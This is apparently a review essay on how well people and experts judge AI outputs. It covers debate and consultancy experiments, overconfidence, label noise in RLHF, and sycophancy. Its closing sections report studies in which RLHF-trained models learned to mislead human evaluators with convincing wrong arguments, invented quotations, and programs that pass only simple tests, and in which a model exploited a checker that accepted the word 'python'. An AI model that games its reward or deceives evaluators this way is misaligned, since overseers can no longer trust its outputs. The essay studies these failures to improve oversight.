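In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants would know very little about. On their own, the 192 participants got 55% of two-option questions right, so they knew perhaps one answer in ten and guessed the rest. They then chatted with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was right 75% of the time. They would have scored about 77% if they had kept the few answers they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, but they scored 71%. Some of them must have overruled the model without good reason. This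 fits a finding by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that people who overestimated their own competence took too little of an AI's advice. Koch (2026) describes their experiment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Evaluators who don't recognise their own incompetence can therefore reject good answers as well as approve bad ones.

### What debate repairs

If evaluators are unlikely to find a mistake themselves, someone else can look for it, as in a debate, where each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, which is typically wrong half the time, and a judge decides whether to accept it.

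Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to answer questions about short stories they could not read. The debaters and consultants, most of them from a university debating team, had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after consultancies. Part of the calibration gap may be due to sample size, since expected calibration error tends to be higher in small samples and there were 154 debates but only 96 consultancies.

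Debate did not eliminate overconfidence among the most confident judges. In both set-ups, judges who were more than 90% sure were right less often than they thought. After debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or straight after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning the judge finally relied on. Judges could have asked for another round for a small score penalty, so they evidently believed they had heard enough.

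When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less evidence than the human debaters and was bad at defending wrong answers. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and had software pick the most persuasive of sixteen drafts of each argument. Its judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

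These judges were underconfident after debates, but their confidence was still informative. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of those verdicts were right, which implies that about 77% of the others were. It probably helped that the judges had been trained, and that nine of the thirty recruits had dropped out in a selection that favoured good explanations and agreement with other judges. The judges probably also benefited from being able to rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that if debaters weren't restricted to the real text, they could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true.

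Judges start with no opinion about a science-fiction story, but people have strong opinions about COVID-19, the subject of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, assessed factual claims about it before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The last column shows the score a judge would have got by always reporting the group's final accuracy as their confidence.

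| | Right before | Right after | Brier score after | Score for a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Consultancy | 61% | 60% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

The judges' Brier score was much better after debates than after consultancies. But even after debates, they would have scored better by reporting the same confidence every time, because their miscalibration hurt their score more than any link between their confidence and their accuracy helped it. Rahman and colleagues found that judges in both set-ups were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

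In 140 consultancies, the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. About half of these judges changed their minds. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancies and 10 in debates. Debate's advantage in accuracy was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for sceptics, and the smaller difference could be chance.

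Debate raises s, the chance in the earlier calculation that a mistake comes to light, because the opponent knows the material and wants to win. The evaluator no longer has to find the contradiction but still has to tell a real one from a debating trick, and debate doesn't directly show them how well they do this. Michael and colleagues hoped that a judge facing arguments too complex to follow would end up uncertain, which would be a safe way to fail. They noted that this requires judges who are well calibrated when they feel sure, which their own judges were not.

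Consultancy is also an easy standard to beat. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it is no better than guessing, whereas people who deferred to GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment would have been right 75% of the time. A harder test is whether debate beats an AI that argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any oversight method had done so with human judges and a frontier model. Their preliminary experiment came fairly close to such a test. Half the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They were right more often than the other participants when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was still no better than the model's. Their Brier scores were also slightly worse, by 0.046, which Recchia and colleagues attribute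 to people becoming less sure of answers that were usually right after hearing both sides.

### Passages from the source or an explanation by an AI

Many AI products help users check answers by showing quotations from a source or a second AI's assessment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They gave 162 people in the United States answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, the researchers had replaced 30% of the true answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation.

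| What people saw | Seconds per right verdict | Answers accepted | Verdicts right | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 72% | 86% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 | 65% | 83% | 19% | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 87% | 81% | 60% | 4.2 |

The figures for wrong answers accepted follow from the acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of help, and the differences could be chance. But people who read explanations approved more than half of the wrong answers, about three times as many as those who read passages, and were just as confident in their verdicts.

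The explanations mainly made people more lenient. By the same calculation, the explanation group also accepted 98% of the right answers, compared with 91% for the full article and 84% for passages. All three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well (d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0), but the explanation group approved answers much more readily. These are estimates from group averages, so individuals may have behaved differently. Greater leniency does little harm when most answers are right and a false approval isn't very harmful, but it is a serious fault when false approvals are what matters. Neither overall accuracy nor average confidence would reveal that fault.

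In one respect, the experiment was an unfavorable test of explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a false one anyway. Participants therefore mostly read an argument for one side, much like the judges in a consultancy, but believed it was a check. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped them more.

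People who saw the passages rejected about one in six correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm the answer. People with the full text were the most accurate at judging answers that drew on several parts of an article, although their lead over the passage group could be due to chance.

### Higher scores, still overestimated

Someone who solves a problem with an AI and hands in the result has in effect approved it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. According to Koch, the participants scored about 3 points higher than a reference population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A second experiment had 452 participants.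 Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, so people had a reason to be honest.

AI can easily raise people's scores while also leading them to overestimate how well they did. It gives a fluent solution to every problem, including those it gets wrong, and a person who can't tell the right solutions from the wrong ones will count too many problems as solved. However, comparing the participants with a reference population is weaker evidence that AI raised their scores than comparing them with a randomly chosen group working without AI, because the participants may have been better at logic to begin with.

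Koch also reports that the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern weakened or vanished among people who used AI, so that low scorers no longer overestimated themselves much more than high scorers did. Koch takes this as a sign that AI separates how good people's work looks from how well they understand it. But the change may simply have occurred because AI brought everyone's score closer to its own, leaving little difference between low and high scorers for people to misjudge.

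Knowing about AI did not seem to protect people from overestimating their own performance. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that what people call AI literacy may be too technical to help them work with these systems. An AI's confidence can also influence a person's. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Feedback on their performance reduced the effect but did not remove it.

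People who use AI do not always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test worth 6 points. The group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points and the group with AI but no further support by 0.53, and the differences between the five groups could be due to chance. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all the groups, although this comparison had to leave out the roughly 300 people who got everything right or everything wrong. The overestimation in the LSAT study may therefore depend on the kind of problem and on how closely people checked the AI's work.

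### Better models, open answers and unusual people

The assistants in the experiments on oversight date from 2022 to 2024 and often revealed their own errors. In their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although GPT-3.5 had chosen the wrong one when asked directly. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. If a newer model gave the same wrong answer however people questioned it, they could not draw out contradictions and would find it much harder to piece together the right answer.

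Better models also make it harder for evaluators to improve accuracy. Suppose an evaluator overturns 40% of the wrong answers they see and 10% of the right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the evaluator raises accuracy to 77.5%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same evaluator lowers accuracy to 87.5%, because there are now far more right answers to overturn than wrong ones. To help, the evaluator would have to overturn very few right answers, which requires knowing when their own objections are reliable.

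Most of these experiments used questions with two possible answers. A participant who suspected that GPT-4 was wrong about the Lojban sentence only had to choose the other answer. Someone who distrusts a ten-page legal memo has to find out what is wrong with it, and nine of its ten points may be right. People may hesitate more to reject such a document, but they may also lower their confidence sooner because there is so much to check. Experiments with two options can't show which tendency is stronger.

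The participants were mostly lay people, and their accuracy varied widely. Ten people researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others got only 50% and 58%. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of two tasks because those participants had beaten the model while working alone, scoring 84% and 89%. A company that wants to hire such high scorers may struggle to recognise them in advance. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, accuracy correlated only weakly with scores on tests of numeracy (0.25) and logical reasoning (0.15). In their main experiment, participants who reported some experience of law, medicine or invented languages did not do detectably better than the rest.

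## How well experts know the limits of their judgment

A company whose lay evaluators approve too many wrong answers can hire specialists instead, but specialists can also fail to notice when a question falls outside their competence. Weather forecasters are good at knowing how far to trust their own judgment, but the evidence below suggests that doctors are much worse at it.

### Forecasters and doctors

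American forecasters have published probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from early programmes that forecasters can state well-calibrated probabilities. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, later checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places by the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. Short-range probabilities were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the forecasts exaggerated the chance of rain, especially from April to September.

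These forecasters used a wide range of probabilities instead of giving the long-run average every morning, and over much of that range it rained about as often as they implied. Their forecasts therefore also showed which days were more likely to be wet, much as evaluator A's reports show which verdicts to check. Some of this accuracy comes from the computer models that forecasters consult.

*Bold and Wrong* describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues (2013) found a very different pattern among doctors. They recruited 118 general internists across the United States and gave them four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case came in four parts: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each part, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

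The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If we read those ratings as 72% and 64%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

This is the hard–easy effect again, and luck can't explain much of it, because earlier research had established how difficult the cases were. The choice of cases may explain more. When 94% of diagnoses are wrong, the symptoms probably point towards some other disease, just as Koriat's misleading questions led most students to the wrong answer. Two hard cases are too few to show how overconfident doctors are about difficult patients in general, but they do show that these doctors could be misled and still feel fairly sure, despite their medical training.

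The doctors asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, but *Bold and Wrong* reports that they generally did not seek more tests or consultations. Doctors who felt more confident asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could have kept them from discovering their mistakes.

Junior doctors in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* showed a similar gap between recognizing a hard case and wanting help with it. They rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than those they got right, and put more effort into them. But they wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that gave them a second opinion whenever they wanted one would review 63% of all cases, including 68% of those they got wrong. If it picked the same number of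 cases at random, it would review 63% of those they got wrong.

The same study found almost no link between doctors' average confidence and their average accuracy (one explained 3% of the variation in the other). A hospital therefore could not find its best diagnosticians by asking who felt surest. Because this result compares doctors with one another, it doesn't show whether each doctor felt surer about the cases they got right.

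### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the successful intuitions of professionals, set out to find where they disagreed about expertise. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues predict the outcome, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An uncertain environment can still meet the first condition. Poker players don't know the next card, but good play reliably improves their odds.

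Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. When the task is unpredictable, a bad decision often turns out well, and the expert learns the wrong lesson.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They state a probability and learn within a day or so whether it rained. Because they write the number down, they also get feedback on their confidence, which most professionals never get. A doctor who was "fairly sure" in March and learns in June that they were wrong may not remember how sure they were.

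Missing feedback can also make an overconfident expert look well calibrated. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 30% of patients with certain symptoms but hears about only a third of these errors, because the other misdiagnosed patients get better anyway or go elsewhere. As far as the doctor can tell, 10% of the diagnoses were wrong. If the doctor felt 90% sure of each diagnosis, that confidence would seem perfectly calibrated, and more years of practice would strengthen that impression.

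Weather forecasting provides a test of this explanation, because a forecaster who predicts whole seasons gets far fewer results to learn from than one who predicts tomorrow's weather. American seasonal outlooks from 1995 to 1998 were indeed poorly calibrated. Their probabilities were off across the board because those years were warmer and wetter than the period from 1961 to 1990 that the forecasters used as a baseline. But the forecasters could still tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones, since events they gave higher probabilities happened more often. This held for temperature at every forecast range and for rain up to a few months ahead.

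Dentistry is a harder test. A dentist who sends a patient for a biopsy learns the result, but one who dismisses an early cancer as harmless may not learn of the mistake for a long time, if ever. If Kahneman and Klein are right, dentists' confidence should be only loosely related to their accuracy. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* gives results for seven cases, listed here from the easiest to the hardest.

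| Case | Participants who were right | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 63% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 63% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 55% | 6.9 |
| 6 | 54% | 6.1 |
| 7 | 35% | 6.3 |

Confidence tends to fall as the cases get harder, but far too little. Participants were slightly more confident about case 7, which about two-thirds of them got wrong, than about case 6, which more than half got right. Their confidence in any one case also correlated strongly with their confidence in the other six (0.69 to 0.77). A rating of 8 may therefore depend more on the person giving it than on the case, which fits Rahnev's finding that average confidence is a stable trait. The sample included students, though, and the results don't show whether practising dentists' confidence matched the difficulty of the cases more closely.

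Evaluators of AI outputs are usually worse placed than dentists. They seldom find out whether an answer they approved was correct. Companies also keep replacing their models, which makes the environment less regular. An evaluator may learn that one model's invented citations look slightly odd, then evaluate a newer model whose invented citations look perfect. Like the seasonal forecasters, that evaluator would be relying on a baseline that no longer holds.

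### Experts checking an AI's judgments

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could tell when an AI evaluator was wrong. The evaluator, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, first scored twelve videos on ten criteria without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

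The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. The experts knew that "the assistant can be wrong" but not that anyone had planted errors. After discarding unsuitable cases, the researchers compared 26 planted errors with 80 AI scores that were right or nearly right.

| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 312 | 960 |
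| Average agreement with the AI (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Expert disagreed (rated agreement 1 or 2) | 44% | 10% |
| Expert revised their own score | 21% | 17% |

The experts' agreement rating for a randomly chosen planted error would be lower than for a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.77). This AUC measures how well the experts could judge the AI, while AUROC2 measures how well they knew when they could judge it.

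The experts caught only 44% of the errors despite an AUC of 0.77 because they were reluctant to disagree. In signal detection terms, catching 44% of the errors with 10% false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.1. Experts with the same d′ and no preference for agreeing or disagreeing would have caught about 71% of the errors, but they would also have objected to about 29% of the correct scores. Some of the experts who missed an error may therefore have had doubts that they expressed as a 3, the middle of the scale. Experts caught bigger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

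Dong and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal that a score needs another look. This signal is less reliable when errors are rarer. In this experiment, a quarter of the scores were planted errors, and nearly three in five disagreements were about one of them. If only 5% of the AI's scores were wrong and the experts behaved the same way, fewer than one in five disagreements would point to a real error.

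The planted errors were probably also easier to judge than many real ones, because the researchers kept only those that an expert could check from the video itself, without outside knowledge of the subject. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an unplanted error that did require such knowledge. It said that DNA replicates in a stage called prophase I, when it actually replicates before the division begins. EduPanel detected the error, but in the first round all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and only one had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. This was the only recorded case of an expert recognising the limits of their knowledge, and the scores alone would not have revealed it.

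### Missing an error and failing to act on it

An evaluator may approve a wrong output because they never noticed the error, or because they noticed it and didn't report it. These failures need different remedies. More knowledge or a better-informed colleague can help an evaluator who missed the error, while one who noticed it may need only a form with room to record doubts, or more time to pursue them.

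Dong and colleagues conclude that their experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. But in that experiment, experts were usually right to keep their own score when the AI made an error. Suppose an expert gives a video 4 for accuracy and then sees that the AI gave it 1 for no good reason. The expert should disagree with the AI and keep the 4. The low revision rate on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that experts saw problems and failed to act.

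The planted errors rarely moved the experts' scores in the wrong direction. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the correct one, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings. The experts gave their own score before they saw the AI's, and this may have protected them. Recchia and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw GPT-4's answer before they began their research. An evaluator who can only approve or reject an AI's output has no earlier score to return to, so an error they don't notice leads to a false approval.

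Evaluators can miss errors even when they know the subject completely. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers judged an AI's answers about papers they had written. Without help, they found answers that were incorrect or incomplete. A checklist of 20 common error patterns then appeared to help them spot problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. They could recognise these errors but hadn't looked for them. A checklist can fix that, but it would have done little for the people who didn't know when DNA replicates.

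At software companies, a colleague reviews a change to a program before it goes live and can send it back if they have doubts. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms to study what happened when they adopted AI coding agents, which can write and change code with little supervision. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. So reviewers were clearly not approving the agents' work without scrutiny. But these results do not show whether they caught a larger or smaller share of the errors, because reviewers would also send back more changes if the code contained more mistakes.

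### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Experts can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The trial involved 16 experienced software developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI, before learning which condition METR had randomly assigned to it. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

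The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Outside experts were even further off. The economists and machine-learning specialists METR asked had both predicted savings of nearly 40%.

These developers were critical of the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, as their predicted times correlated with the actual ones at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how AI affected the time they took.

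Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this. A developer who expects a task to take two hours finds out the same day whether it did, and gets thousands of such results over the years. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so a developer never sees how much time AI saved or added. They have to infer it, perhaps from how much typing they avoided or how hard the work felt. Some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

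The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held back tasks for that reason, which removed the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

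These developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made the developers 6% faster overall but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. However, these estimates come from the same flawed sample.

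Later evidence also points to gains. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helped.

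The finding that people misjudge AI's effect on their work is harder to update than the slowdown, because it requires both a measurement of that effect and the participants' own estimates of it. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had collected both, its own trial of 16 developers. People's estimates have grown since then. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

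METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, but it acknowledges that the employees may have overcorrected or may do different work.

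## Why unrecognised errors do more harm in AI training

Suppose two evaluators read the chatbot's wrong answer about the tenancy deposit, and neither knows enough law to judge it. The first says so. The company can then leave the answer out of its training data, give the label less weight, or ask a lawyer. The second sees nothing difficult in the question and approves the answer. Nothing marks that approval as doubtful, so nobody checks it. The reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and the language model learns to produce more of them.

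Evaluators' mistakes do more damage to training when they keep recurring on the same kind of answer than when they are random. Training can still work despite many random mistakes, even if nobody notices them.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that evaluators who made no mistakes would prefer answer X to answer Y with probability P. Now give every label the same chance, ε, of coming out the wrong way round. A label favours X either because the evaluator preferred X and the label stayed as it was, or because the evaluator preferred Y and the label flipped:

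share of labels for X = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

If P is 80% and ε is 20%, X gets 68% of the labels, which is a smaller lead but still a majority. The same holds for any ε below one half, because the distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which is positive. The reward model therefore still ranks the options correctly.

Random errors weaken the signal from labels. In a close comparison, the number of labels needed to find the better answer grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. An error rate of 20% nearly triples the number of labels needed, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 25. This is expensive, but a company can overcome random error by buying more labels.

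This stops working when the chance of a mistake depends on what the answer looks like. Suppose evaluators would normally prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, but 70% of their labels flip when the wrong answer cites an invented statute. The correct answer then gets (1 − 1.4) × 0.9 + 0.7, or 34% of the labels. The reward model will score the invented statute higher, and more labels will make that result more certain. This problem is hard to see in the average error rate. If such pairs make up 5% of the data and evaluators mislabel 10% of the rest, the overall error rate is 13%.

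Errors that all run in one direction can change which answer the labels favour, even when far fewer than half the labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of labels should favour the correct answer. If 30% of all labels are flipped at random, 54% still favour it. If evaluators instead switch 30% of the labels that should favour the correct answer, and no others, only 42% favour it. A model trained on the second set would learn to prefer the wrong answer, although only 18% of its labels are wrong, compared with 30% in the first.

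*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar boundary for models that learn from a checker that marks each answer right or wrong. In its mathematical model, accuracy rises if the share of correct answers the checker accepts is larger than the share of incorrect answers it accepts, drifts if the two shares are equal, and falls if the first is smaller. When both kinds of error occur at rate ε, the first share minus the second is 1 − 2ε.

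### Twenty-five evaluators who make the same mistake

Suppose a company tries to solve the problem by showing each answer to several evaluators, who vote independently, and accepting whatever the majority approves. Each evaluator has a 30% chance of approving an ordinary wrong answer, but one kind of wrong answer is so convincing that each has a 95% chance of approving it.

| Evaluators voting | Ordinary wrong answer accepted | Convincing wrong answer accepted |
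|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 5 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 2% | practically 100% |

Majority voting works very well against ordinary mistakes, but not against convincing ones. Suppose an AI gives 400 wrong answers. Each evaluator has a 30% chance of approving any of the 390 ordinary ones, and every evaluator approves the ten convincing ones. A single evaluator will approve about 127 of the 400, and a panel of 25 will approve about 17, including all ten convincing answers. Voting can also fail when an error fools only slightly more than half of evaluators. If each evaluator has a 55% chance of approving a wrong answer, a panel of 25 accepts it 69% of the time.

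Companies often check the quality of their labels by measuring how much evaluators agree. This check would make the worst labels look the most reliable, because two evaluators give the same verdict on a convincing wrong answer about 90% of the time, but on an ordinary one only 58% of the time.

Koriat's work on confidence suggests that people are least likely to notice the errors they share with others. The cues that lead many people to the same mistake also tend to make them confident that they are right. This is the main reason to expect unrecognised errors to be systematic, though some will be personal slips that a vote would remove.

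Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily bring in independent opinions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training, and cites one in which nine leading AI judges counted for only about two independent votes. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about evidence that an AI system is safe. Ten papers that each point to safety may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, in which case they give far less assurance than ten independent results would.

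### What optimisation does with the mistake

So far, the convincing answer has only got into the data. Training then makes it more common. In a standard idealised description of RLHF, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use for their analysis, training changes how often the model gives each answer according to the rule

new share ∝ old share × e^(β × score)

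where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Consider a hard question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time. Another 85% of its answers are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing. Suppose the reward model gives plainly wrong answers 0, correct answers 1 and convincing wrong answers 1.5, because evaluators slightly prefer their smoothness.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincing but wrong | Average score |
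|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 20% | 63% | 17% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 61% | 1.19 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.2% | 91% | 1.45 |

With moderate training, the model gives more correct answers and far fewer plainly wrong ones. Stronger training then drives out the correct answers too, while the average score keeps rising, so a company that watched only the score would think the model was still improving. Random errors in the labels shrink the gaps between scores, much as a lower β would. The company can make up for that by optimising harder, which is what causes the damage when the errors are systematic.

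Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Training makes agreement more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, agreeing answers have a higher weight e^(β × score) on average than corrections, where β is the strength of optimisation. When optimisation is weak, this means that agreeing answers must have a higher average score than corrections. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score higher on average. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief before training, there is almost nothing to amplify. In their computer experiments, agreeing answers often scored higher, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

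Experiments with automatic checkers are a cleaner test because researchers can introduce a particular kind of error and still know the right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model solved less than 1% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 86% when trained with a sound checker.

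Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Some software tests also accept faulty programs without giving the model anything to exploit. Training with one such set of tests raised the reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems. Random errors can still do harm, however. A different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, and in another study random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 31 points, depending on the model and the set-up.

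A checker's error rate can also change as the model it checks improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI checker caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a stronger one. If a company measures its evaluators' accuracy only once, on an early model's outputs, further training may make that figure out of date. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem with AI systems that do research, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they miss.

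### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to show this with people. The researchers trained two small language models further with RLHF. One chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without being told which were which.

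For the reading questions, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to check each answer against the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model built either from people's verdicts on similar arguments or from general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

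| | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, general reward | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming. Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 points, although the models hardly got better at the tasks. After the models' task-specific training, evaluators were less accurate than chance on the reading questions. This was not from lack of effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

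The evaluators also became more confident in their false approvals. On the reading questions, more of them approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. On programming, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the students knew that a program can always hide a bug. (The payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure, so these figures are not true probabilities.)

The outputs suggest how the training had this effect. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations were more relevant. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs now passed. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote,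 although it passed 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58%.
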